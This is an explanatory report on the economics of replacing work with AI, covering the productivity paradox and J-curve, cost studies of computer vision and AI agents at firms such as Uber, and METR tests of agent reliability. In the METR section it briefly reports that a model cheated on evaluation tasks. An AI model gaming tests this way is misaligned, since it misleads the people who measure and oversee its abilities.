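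Young women who reached working age after the change did better. One of the most common jobs for American women was no longer a dependable option, but they were as likely to be employed as young women had been before the change. More of them became office clerks or took less skilled service jobs, some in new kinds of work. Because the study compares cities, it could miss an effect that reached all of them at once, such as lower pay for clerks across the country.

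## Statistical studies of computers and firm productivity

In 1990, Paul David wrote about the electric factory because computers puzzled economists. American firms had been buying computers for decades, yet between 1973 and 1995 output per hour of work grew by only about 1.5 percent a year, roughly half the rate in the years after World War II. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this mismatch the *productivity paradox*.

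Productivity growth picked up around 1995. In a draft of *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) put growth over the next five years at about double the average of the previous 25. By then economists had several explanations for the apparent delay, and not all of them involved a real one.

### Explanations for the paradox

Perhaps firms had too few computers to affect national figures, as the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued. Equipment adds to growth roughly in proportion to its share of costs. If computers make up 1 percent of costs and firms use 20 percent more of them each year, they add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk on technology and growth, put computers at about 5 percent of the value of American business equipment in the late 1980s and half that a decade earlier. On this view there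 was no delay to explain, because computers earned about the same return as other equipment and their effect became visible once firms had enough of them.

The statistics may also have missed some of the gains. Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe a wholesaler that installed a computer system to manage its stock, then kept fewer of each item but carried many more kinds. Its total inventory hardly changed, so the total showed no improvement, but a close study of the firm found that its productivity grew by over 9 percent a quarter. But errors of this kind can explain a slowdown only if they got worse when growth slowed, and it isn't obvious that they did in 1973.

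Some of the gains may have come at the expense of competitors. A shop that uses a computer to target its advertising may win customers from the shop across the street. Buying the computer then makes sense for the owner, even though the country produces no more than before.

David's explanation was that firms had to reorganize before computers could do much for them, as factories had to with electric motors. If so, a firm should gain little in the first year after buying computers and much more several years later. Oliner and Sichel's explanation gives no reason to expect such a rise.

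### Returns that grow over several years

Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) tested this on 527 large American firms, using data from 1987 to 1994. For each firm, they estimated how much output should have grown given its additional workers and ordinary equipment. They then checked whether the remaining growth was larger in firms that had added more computers.

Over one year, computers added about as much to output as they cost, which is the normal return on equipment. Over five to seven years, they added up to five times as much. On the highest estimate, a firm whose new computers cost $1 million a year would get about $1 million of extra annual output at first and $5 million a few years later. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attribute the increase to changes in how the firms worked, which took years.

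Poor data could produce part of this pattern. If a survey miscounts a firm's computers, the error distorts a one-year change much more than a seven-year change, and such errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is. Brynjolfsson and Hitt used several statistical methods to correct for biases, but their results can't show how much of a firm's gain came from its rivals.

In a 2002 study, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt provided more direct evidence by combining data on computers with a survey of how a few hundred large American firms organized their work. Firms with more computers tended to leave more decisions to teams and ordinary employees, and to hire more educated people. Computers also contributed more to output in firms with these practices. This makes sense if computers help mainly by giving employees information, because employees need the skill and authority to act on it.

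The firms chose their own methods, so good managers may have bought computers, delegated decisions and raised output, even if neither the computers nor the delegation caused the increase. But *Beyond Computation*, a research review by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, found evidence in case studies of individual companies too that reorganization greatly affected the value of computers.

### How much firms invest besides the computers

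Reorganization is hard to value because accountants treat most of it as an everyday expense. A company's books list its computers as assets, but not the months its staff spent learning to use them. Economists have therefore tried to infer the value of this complementary investment from share prices. If investors value a firm at more than its listed assets, the difference may reflect assets missing from the books.

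A draft of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) cites an earlier estimate that each dollar of computer hardware and software was associated with about $12 of a firm's market value, compared with about $1 for each dollar of ordinary assets. If investors were right, a firm with $1 million of computers also had about $11 million of trained staff, new procedures and other assets not on its balance sheet. The common claim that complementary investment is about ten times the spending on computers comes from this estimate.

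That ratio is very uncertain, with a margin of error from about $4 to $20 of market value per dollar of computers. It also measures what investors would pay, not what firms spent. Successful firms may have both high share prices and plenty of money for computers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a ratio of $10 for their main results but also try values as low as $2.

### The productivity J-curve

If firms invest this much in things that statisticians don't count, official productivity figures will be wrong in a predictable way. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. It buys a computer system and takes 10 of them off production for two years to redesign the work and train the others. All 100 then go back to making goods, and the new methods let them produce 10 percent more than before. The table leaves out the price of the computers:

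| Year | Employees making goods | Employees reorganizing | Goods produced ($ million) | Measured output per employee ($) | Goods plus reorganization ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 9 | 90,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 9 | 90,000 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 11 | 110,000 | 11 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then jumps by 22 percent, but both figures are misleading because they leave out something valuable that the firm produced in the first two years. When that output is included at its cost of $1 million a year, as in the last column, productivity does not fall.

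In the third year, the firm is using $2 million of new procedures and training that aren't counted among its inputs. If their rental price is 20 percent a year, $400,000 of the extra $1 million is the return on that earlier investment. The true gain in productivity is the remaining $600,000, or 6 percent. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*, because measured productivity dips before it rises.

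In a whole economy, some firms are investing while others already benefit, so the errors partly cancel out. What matters is whether investment is growing faster than the stock of capital. In simplified notation, official statistics understate growth in *total factor productivity* (output relative to all the labor and capital used) by

*E* = (*m* − 1) × *s* × (*i* − *k*).

Here *m* is the market value that goes with each dollar of measured investment, *s* is that investment's share of national output, *i* is its growth rate and *k* is the growth rate of capital. If *m* is 10, computer investment is 1 percent of output and grows by 12 percent a year, and capital grows by 4 percent, the statistics understate growth by 9 × 0.01 × 0.08, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. If the boom ends and computer investment grows by only 2 percent, they overstate growth by about 0.2 points. When computer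 investment and capital grow at the same rate, there is no error. Investors value each dollar of research spending at two to three dollars, but this spending has grown steadily for decades, so it hardly distorts the figures.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2021) estimate that by the end of 2017 American productivity was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures showed. Software accounts for most of the difference.

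Brynjolfsson is an author of nearly all the studies described so far, so tests by other researchers are useful. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied the method to listed companies in five countries between 2006 and 2020. They found that official figures understated American productivity growth by up to 1.4 percentage points because of software, but the error was much smaller in France, Germany, Britain and Japan. Productivity growth was slow in all five countries in the 2010s, so uncounted investment can't be the main reason for it everywhere.

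Bounfour and colleagues suggest that European and Japanese firms bought American software and avoided expensive reorganization. American share prices may instead have been high for other reasons, in which case this method would overstate hidden investment there. The researchers also lacked software figures for individual companies, so they estimated them mainly from industry averages.

### AI in American factories

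The J-curve in these studies is mostly a measurement error, but reorganization can also reduce a firm's actual output. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for such losses in US Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers. About 23 percent of plants used AI in 2021, mainly software for forecasting, inspecting products and running machines. This was before companies had chatbots or AI agents.

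They estimated the early effect on productivity in three ways. Each estimate is for an increase in AI use of one standard deviation, a measure of how much plants or firms typically differ:

| Comparison | Estimated change in productivity (%) |
|---|---|
| Plants with more and less AI in 2021, adjusted for many other differences | −1.3 |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | −2 |
| Plants that used more AI only because they had the expertise | −44 |

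The last estimate applies to only about 3 percent of plants and is much less reliable than the others. It compares plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with plants whose managers did not. Plants without this obstacle used slightly more AI, by 0.08 standard deviations, and produced about 6 percent less per worker. The method assumes the small difference in AI use caused the whole gap in output, which implies a very large loss when AI use rises by a full standard deviation. If the two groups differed in some other way that affected output, the estimate could be far too high. McElheran and colleagues ran several checks that support the method, but even if it is sound, the margin of error runs from about 13 to 65 percent.

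The other two estimates show a small average loss. The method that produced the 44 percent figure also gives possible reasons why output fell. Plants that adopted AI had more half-finished goods waiting between steps, bought more robots and employed fewer people. The losses were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old, many of which gave up management routines that had worked well, such as having ordinary workers review production figures. Abandoning these routines may account for about half of the loss at old plants. This kind of loss is a real effect of adoption that better statistics would not remove.

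The surveys did not record when each firm began using AI, so it is unknown how long the loss lasts. Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years, but sales per worker grew only about 0.3 percent more for each standard deviation of AI use. That is roughly a sixth of the 2 percent loss measured over the previous five years. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure productivity differently, but it suggests that the average firm had not recovered by 2021. The youngest firms did better, with extra growth of about 2 percent. All these estimates may be too high because they leave out firms that closed.

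### Unmeasured investment or disappointing technology

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, question whether computers did much for the industries that used them. They compared 387 American manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009. Output per worker grew much faster in industries that put a larger share of their investment into computers, but almost entirely because some of those industries made computers. Among industries that didn't make computers, heavy users gained a lead of at most a few percent over light users in the late 1990s and had lost it by 2009.

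In industries that used other advanced equipment, such as computer-controlled machine tools, output per worker did grow faster than elsewhere in the 1980s and 1990s, but not after 1999. Even in those two decades, their total output did not grow faster. In the 1990s it fell relative to other industries, and output per worker rose only because employment fell more. This is odd if computers were making production cheaper, since lower costs should help an industry sell more.

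Their results cover only manufacturing, and retailers or banks may have gained more. Foreign competition unrelated to computers could also have reduced output in these industries. Still, the contrast with the large gains Brynjolfsson and Hitt found for individual firms is what one would expect if some firms had gained at their competitors' expense. It could also mean that only a minority of firms reorganized well, too few to change the industry average much.

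The surge of the late 1990s also faded. Total factor productivity grew by 1.63 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by only 0.40 percent from 2005 to 2017. In the 2018 draft, adjusting for uncounted investment increases this slowdown from 1.23 to 1.68 percentage points, because the adjustment adds more to growth in the earlier period. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2020), productivity was already 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004, so about 70 percent of the gap estimated for 2017 existed by then. The need to reorganize can explain a delay before gains arrive, but it can't explain why they fade after ten years.

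While a firm is still reorganizing, it is very hard to tell a useful investment from a wasted one. For the firm with 100 employees, the first two years look the same in the accounts whether the new methods later raise output by 10 percent or prove worthless. Share prices reflect what investors expect, but investors can be wrong, and the value they put on each dollar of research has varied considerably over the years. The J-curve therefore can't show that a technology with poor results so far will eventually pay off. For AI, the Economic Innovation Group compared productivity growth across sectors with their AI use in 2025 and found mixed results, which could fit both explanations.

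### Slow productivity growth does not mean slow replacement

A firm can replace workers without becoming much more productive. Suppose it pays ten people a total of $600,000 a year and replaces them with AI agents whose full cost is $580,000. If the firm's total costs are $10 million, they fall by only 0.2 percent. Even rapid replacement might not show up in productivity statistics if it began as soon as AI became slightly cheaper.

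Productivity can also rise without a clear loss of jobs, as it did when North Carolina cotton mills adopted electricity. A firm that produces more per worker and sells the extra output needs as many people as before.

The productivity paradox is therefore only indirect evidence about how fast machines replace people. It shows that firms can take years to benefit from a new technology, which gives them a reason to be cautious, but some cut jobs before they benefit. Among the industries Acemoglu and colleagues studied, those that used computers heavily lost jobs faster than the others in the 1990s, with little gain in productivity. This relative decline stopped around 2000. McElheran and colleagues likewise found job cuts at plants where AI had reduced productivity. Yet manufacturers that used more AI in 2017 added slightly more jobs over the next four years than other manufacturers did, and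 the data do not show whether they were refilling the jobs they had cut or filling new ones.

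## Cost studies of replacing human work with AI

Some of the most detailed estimates of the full cost of replacing workers with AI are for *computer vision*, AI that interprets images.

### Pricing a computer-vision system against wages

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small bakery. Its five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 percent of their time checking by eye that ingredients haven't spoiled. A camera and a trained AI system could do the checking and save the bakery about $14,000 a year.

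By their estimate, such a system costs $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Over five years, at 5 percent interest, the total is about $2.9 million, not counting training data. A bakery would need about 220 bakers to save that much. Like the reaper's adoption threshold, this one depends on scale, and it is high even though computing costs only about 40 cents an hour. If we compared only running costs with wages, the system would have become cheaper than human work long ago.

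Svanberg and colleagues made the same comparison for the whole economy. From a government database of job tasks, they chose 420 that computer vision might do, such as inspecting products or reading X-rays. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be. They then estimated the cost of an equally accurate system and compared that cost with what firms of different sizes pay for the work.

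These tasks account for 1.6 percent of pay in American businesses outside farming. Firms would save money by automating tasks that make up 23 percent of that pay, or about 0.4 percent of all pay. Most firms are simply too small. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9 percent of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. The result changes with the assumptions:

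| Assumption | Share of pay for vision tasks worth automating (%) |
|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system | 23 |
| The same, but the AI's work is worth twice a worker's | 30 |
| Data and computing are free, and a small team does the engineering | 49 |
| One system does each task for the whole country | 88 |

The engineering costs are a weak point because Svanberg and colleagues took them from a single project, which forecast demand and did not interpret images, and applied them to every task. But they also tried cutting engineering costs to a fifth, and no single change in costs raised the share above 33 percent. Many small firms each do a little vision work, so each further cut in cost makes automation worthwhile for only a few more of them.

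The third row of the table is closer to what a firm faces when an existing model can do the task without further training. The engineering still costs $165,000 at the start and $122,840 a year after that, so the bakery would need about 55 bakers.

### Why the last points of accuracy cost most

Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a firm either automates a task completely or leaves it to people. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the earlier study, assumes that firms can choose how much of a task to automate.

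To calculate how much labor a partly accurate system saves, they assumed that the time a person needs for a decision depends on how much uncertainty is left. Suppose a zoologist has to identify an animal that is equally likely to be any of 256 species. That takes eight yes-or-no questions, each halving the list. If the AI narrows the list to four species, the zoologist needs only two more questions, so the AI has saved three quarters of the work.

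They then trained an image-recognition model with 80 combinations of data quantity, model size and number of categories. From the results they estimated how much labor a system of a given size would save, and found that each further saving costs more than the last. When the task is to choose between two categories, such as defective or not, a small system saves 80 percent of the labor, and a larger one that takes about 100 times as much computing to train saves 91 percent. With 500 categories, the same increase in computing raises the saving from 35 to 75 percent.

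A firm should stop improving its system when the next improvement would cost more than the labor it saves. Where that point lies depends on how many firms share the cost. Suppose each firm spends $100,000 a year on a task. A system that does 80 percent of it costs $30,000 a year, one that does 91 percent costs $50,000, and one that does all of it costs $200,000. The table shows what each firm would pay for its share of the system and its remaining labor:

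| Firms sharing the system | AI does 80% | AI does 91% | AI does 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $59,000 | $200,000 |
| 10 | $23,000 | $14,000 | $20,000 |
| 100 | $20,300 | $9,500 | $2,000 |

A firm acting alone does best with the least accurate system and keeps people for a fifth of the work. Ten firms acting together do best with the moderately accurate one, and a hundred do best by automating the task completely.

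If each American firm has its own system, Li and colleagues estimate that it pays to automate 10.8 percent of the labor that computer vision could replace. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 points of this and full automation for 2.4. The share rises to 96.7 percent if all the firms in an industry group share a system, and to 99.6 percent, nearly all of it full automation, if the whole economy shares one. Even that labor makes up less than 4 percent of all American pay, because most work isn't visual.

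The firm-level figure is lower than the earlier 23 percent because Li and colleagues counted only the visual part of each task, so the difference doesn't mean that computer vision became more expensive. A truck driver inspecting a vehicle, for instance, also listens to the engine, and they left that work out. Each system therefore saves less labor to offset its fixed cost.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best choice in the long run as well as during a transition. Their figures support this only when each firm pays for its own system. When firms share a system, the reason for keeping people on part of the task mostly disappears.

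Sharing may be difficult, however. Svanberg and colleagues point out that a system trained to find broken bones in X-rays may not be able to find tumors in ultrasound images. Firms may also refuse to hand over the data needed to train a shared system, and a seller has to persuade them one at a time. For these reasons, they expected computer vision to spread more through falling costs than through shared systems. If the cost of a system fell by half every year, half of the vision work would be worth automating by 2026. At 10 percent a year, less than half would be worth automating even in 2042.

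### What an AI agent costs

Most AI agents use language models that firms already share by renting them from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, much as small farmers hired a neighbor's reaper. The developer pays to build the model, and customers usually pay by the *token*, a piece of text about the length of a short word. The fixed cost of the model therefore no longer keeps small firms from using agents, but each firm still has to fit the agent into its own work.

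The ride-hailing company Uber has described its spending on agents in unusual detail. Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, an account by one of its engineers, breaks the bill for tokens into six factors:

spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token.

A turn begins when the user gives an instruction. To carry it out, the agent may send the model many requests as it searches files, writes code and runs tests. The developer sets the price per token, but the customer can influence most of the other factors in the cost.

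Tokens are only part of the full cost. The table lists the other parts, with figures from Medisetty's account where it gives them. The range for heavy users comes from Futuriom's *Enterprise AI Profile* (2026), and the checking time comes from OpenAI's GDPval test (2025).

| Part of the full cost | What the money pays for | Available figures |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | $500 to $2,000 a month for a heavy user at Uber |
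| Retries | Failed attempts and needless searching | One question took an agent 20 minutes, with three errors and a wrong answer; with better access to company data it took 38 seconds |
| Integration | Connecting the agent to the firm's records and tools | Uber linked data from more than 30 internal systems; no price |
| Checking | People's time to review the work | More than an hour per comparison for GDPval's expert graders |
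| Security | Control over what the agent can reach | Uber runs more than 1,000 tool servers through one checkpoint; no price |
| Upkeep | Testing and switching when models change | The best model for a job at Uber changes every few weeks; no price |
| Errors | Losses from mistakes that nobody catches | Uber tracks how often it has to undo an agent's changes; no price |

Only the first row gives an amount in dollars. Much of the rest is skilled employees' time, which doesn't get cheaper when tokens do. Uber can spread its integration work over thousands of users, but a firm with 20 employees might need some of the same work for far fewer users. The cost in the last row depends on how often agents fail.

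Subscription prices can understate the full price of tokens. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, used about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI but paid each company only $100, under subscription plans that large companies can no longer buy. An agent that is cheaper than a worker at the subscription price might not be cheaper at the full price.

### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

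Tokens have become much cheaper, yet companies spend more on them. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, cites an index in which token prices have fallen by more than 90 percent since 2023, while spending on language models has doubled since late 2025. The consulting firm Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while companies' use of tokens grew by 450 percent. If both figures describe the same companies, their spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level.

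Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. But these figures are totals, so they don't show whether a given task costs more. Companies may be giving agents more tasks, longer tasks, or both.

The cost of a task can grow faster than the number of requests it takes, because an agent sends the model the whole history of its work with every request. Suppose each request adds 2,000 tokens to the history. A task of 10 requests then uses 110,000 tokens of input, while a task of 40 requests uses 1.64 million, or about 15 times as many. If the price of a token falls by 90 percent and the firm moves from the shorter task to the longer one, its cost per task still rises by about half.

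Developers reduce this cost by caching the history, which means storing it temporarily. At the prices Medisetty gives, reading stored text costs a tenth of the normal input price, while storing it costs 1.25 times that price for five minutes or twice that price for an hour. If an engineer pauses for ten minutes between turns, the five-minute copy expires each time and the history has to be stored again. Over five turns, this would cost 6.25 times the normal price of the history (5 × 1.25). With one-hour storage, the history would be stored once and read four times, for a total of 2.4 times the normal price (2 + 4 × 0.1). Uber switched to one-hour storage for this reason.

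With changes like this, and using the same model throughout, Uber cut its cost per 1,000 requests by almost 34 percent from the peak and its cost per session by 52 percent. The session figures begin only in late May and the peak was in June, so the 52 percent drop may partly reflect an unusually expensive month. Agents made 9.4 times as many requests per week in August 2026 as in February. Uber's total spending rose over the whole period but has been roughly stable since April. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) also describes total spending as stable, despite its title.

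The cost that matters for replacing workers is the cost of doing a particular task well enough. That cost can fall quickly while a company's total AI bill grows, because the company keeps finding more and harder work for its agents. A rising bill therefore doesn't mean that AI is becoming more expensive compared with workers.

### The bills at Nvidia and Uber

In April 2026, Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, told Axios that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees" (Fortune, 2026). Many news sites treated the remark as evidence that AI costs more than the people it might replace.

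Catanzaro's AI research team, however, builds Nvidia's Nemotron models, and building models takes a great deal of computing no matter how many people work on them. om.co's *With AI, Headline isn't the story* (2026) points out that a company using AI for payroll or customer support has very different costs. In the same month, Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*, quoted Catanzaro as saying that his researchers' main complaint was that they wanted more computing. Nvidia was paying for more research. The remark doesn't separate the computing used to build models from the computing used by AI assistants, so it doesn't show what it would cost to replace a researcher.

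The Information reported in April that Uber had used up its annual AI budget within a few months. The company had encouraged engineers to use AI coding tools, especially Anthropic's Claude Code, as much as possible, and ranked the heaviest users on leaderboards. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already".

Uber spent more on AI coding tools than it had planned, but there is no sign that it spent more on them than on its engineers' pay. It later limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each tool. Willison calculated that an engineer who reached the limit on two tools would spend $36,000 a year, about 11 percent of the $330,000 that Uber's median American engineer earns.

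At those prices, agents wouldn't have to replace many engineers to pay for themselves. If nine engineers with agents could do the work of ten without them, Uber would save $330,000 in pay and spend at most $324,000 on tokens, roughly breaking even before the costs of integration and checking. With any greater gain, Uber could employ fewer engineers or get more done.

So far Uber seems to have chosen to get more done. According to the engineering institution IET, it bought the tools to speed up the work of its 5,000 engineers. By August, agents accounted for more than 70 percent of the code changes submitted at Uber. This figure doesn't measure the agents' share of the engineers' work, because an agent can produce many small changes of little value. DX, a company that measures programmers' productivity, says Uber also tried counting the years of work saved. Uber gave up on this measure partly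 because it made employees anxious about being replaced and didn't provide the information managers wanted.

Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that he could not yet link the use of these tools to more useful features for customers. He also said Uber would have to start weighing spending on tokens against headcount. Uber might therefore hire fewer engineers in future, but in the spring of 2026 it was paying for additional output without knowing what it was worth.

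### Whether price limits the use of AI

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, used Anthropic's own data to study companies that connect their software directly to its models and pay by the token. In a sample of this traffic, the most-used tasks tended to cost more than the less-used ones. They concluded that businesses were not very sensitive to price, and that what the models could do and how much the work was worth mattered more.

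The correlation is weak evidence for the first part of this conclusion because it compares different tasks, and expensive tasks are often more valuable. Suppose fixing a software fault costs $2 in tokens and saves $60 of a programmer's time, while answering a product question costs 2 cents and saves 50 cents. A firm might well use AI more for the first task, even though it costs 100 times as much. The firm could still cut back quickly if the price of either task rose. To measure how sensitive firms are to price, researchers would need to see how much firms' use of AI for the same task changes when its price changes.

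The data also leave out any task for which AI was too expensive to use at all. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that such tasks made up 77 percent of computer vision work by value. Finally, tokens may be a small part of the full cost. If they make up 5 percent, doubling their price raises the full cost by only 5 percent, and even a firm that watched its costs closely might hardly react.

When Uber's token bill became large, the company set spending limits, moved simpler work to cheaper models and made its agents waste fewer tokens. Price clearly mattered to Uber, but it still gave its agents more work than before. Uber is only one company, and it has many engineers who could make such changes.

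Appel and colleagues have better evidence of a different obstacle, which is getting AI the information it needs. Customers who used AI for complex tasks tended to give it much more to read, but the returns diminished quickly. Across tasks, a 1 percent increase in input length went with only a 0.38 percent increase in output length, so twice as much input went with about 30 percent more output. Programmers keep most of what an agent needs together in their code files, but an agent planning how to sell to an important client might need to know things that only a few salespeople remember. A company would first have to collect and record that knowledge, and cheaper tokens would do little to reduce that cost.

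## Controlled tests of how reliable AI agents are

An employer considering replacing a bookkeeper with an AI agent needs to know more than the agent's average success rate. A month's accounts take many steps and have to be right every month, and someone has to notice when they are wrong.

### How small errors add up

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has about a 61 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of correctly finishing a task with fifty steps that all have to be right. With a hundred steps, the chance is 37 percent. To finish fifty-step tasks correctly 99 percent of the time, the agent could make only about one mistake in 5,000 steps, instead of one in 100.

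This arithmetic is too harsh on agents that can correct themselves. An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and fix the faulty line. If it repairs a share *r* of its mistakes before they do any harm, its chance of finishing fifty steps correctly is

(1 − 0.01 × (1 − *r*))⁵⁰.

An agent that repairs half of its mistakes finishes 78 percent of the tasks, and one that repairs 95 percent finishes about 98 percent. But an agent can only repair a mistake if there is some sign of it. A program crash is a clear sign, but if the agent writes a letter offering a supplier the wrong discount, there is no sign of the mistake until the supplier accepts.

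Mistakes also tend to cluster in certain tasks. In an extreme case, an agent makes no mistakes in nine tasks out of ten and gets a tenth of the steps wrong in the remaining one. It still gets 99 percent of all steps right, but it finishes 90 percent of the tasks, compared with 61 percent if the mistakes were spread evenly. An employer could make good use of this agent if there were a way to predict which tasks it would get wrong.

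### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks is the *time horizon*, developed at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50 percent time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. They found that horizons had grown mainly because newer models were more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes.

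METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests on tasks that a program can score, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

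The same curve gives a much shorter task length at 80 percent success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50 percent success rate on tasks about 12 hours long and an 80 percent success rate on tasks only 70 minutes long.

Later models soon became too capable for the test to measure well. METR (2026) estimated the 50 percent horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 40 hours, when every attempt in which the model cheated was counted as a failure. Counting those attempts as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours. METR did not consider either number a robust measurement.

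METR then added longer tasks and published the results in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. However, most of the figures for how long the new tasks take people are estimates.

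The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every method tried. But the horizons were 28 to 47 percent longer when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its human times.

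The gap between 50 and 80 percent success matters less when agents improve this quickly. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. In Metavert's figures for three recent models, the 50 percent horizon is five to ten times the 80 percent horizon. If both keep growing at the same rate, as they have so far, agents will reach 80 percent success on tasks of a given length about nine to twelve months after they reach 50 percent. But even at 80 percent, few employers would replace a bookkeeper with an agent, because it would get the accounts wrong one month in five.

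### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Researchers can only estimate it by extending a curve from the results they have. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple curve in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, published by Forethought. He suggested that an agent has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning its chance of failing in the next minute's worth of human work is the same throughout the task. This would make sense if a task consisted of many steps and a mistake at any of them could end the attempt, as in the fifty-step calculation.

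The 50 percent horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

Ord withdrew this proposal in February 2026, in Ord, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve. In that curve, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

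*p* = 0.5 ^ ((*t* / *h*) ^ *k*),

where *h* is the 50 percent horizon. If *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant. If *k* is below 1, an agent is most likely to fail early in a task and becomes less likely to fail as it goes on. Every model had a *k* clearly below 1, usually around 0.6, and newer models hardly differed from older ones in this respect.

The table uses Metavert's figures to compare both versions with the 80 percent horizons from METR's own curve:

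| Model | 50% horizon (hours) | 80% horizon, METR (minutes) | 80% horizon if *k* = 1 (minutes) | 80% horizon if *k* = 0.6 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 | 49 | 95 | 44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 | 66 | 114 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 | 70 | 232 | 109 |

If the hazard rate were constant, the 80 percent horizon would be longer than METR's estimate for all three models. The difference is within METR's margins of error for the first two models but not for Claude Opus 4.6.

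An agent's hazard rate can fall even if the agent doesn't become more careful as it works. If some tasks suit an agent and others don't, it fails early on the unsuitable ones, and the runs that continue are mostly on tasks it can do. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

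The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. With a constant hazard rate, the 30-minute tasks should have been much harder. Fithian concludes that advancing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than advancing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

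The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. For a model with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, a constant hazard rate gives a 99 percent horizon of about ten minutes, while a *k* of 0.6 gives 37 seconds. At the current doubling time, the 99 percent horizon would take about three years to grow from 37 seconds to 12 hours. But Ord reports that the type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better and gives a 99 percent horizon about twenty times longer, a difference of about 16 months of progress. Ord thinks much useful work needs 99 percent reliability, and considers estimates of when agents will reach it deeply uncertain.

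The people METR tested had a *k* of about 0.37, so they would do worse on short tasks and better on long ones than an agent with the same 50 percent horizon. On tasks ten times as long as the horizon, the formula gives people a success rate of about 20 percent and agents about 6 percent. On tasks a tenth as long as the horizon, it gives people 74 percent and agents 84 percent.

### Being right every time

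An agent that succeeds at a task once may fail when it tries again. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues had 18 models answer each question six times, then calculated how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers.

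The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries, but got all 16 answers right for only 86 percent of the groups on average. Small differences between models also grew when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 percentage points below GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points below it on the stricter measure.

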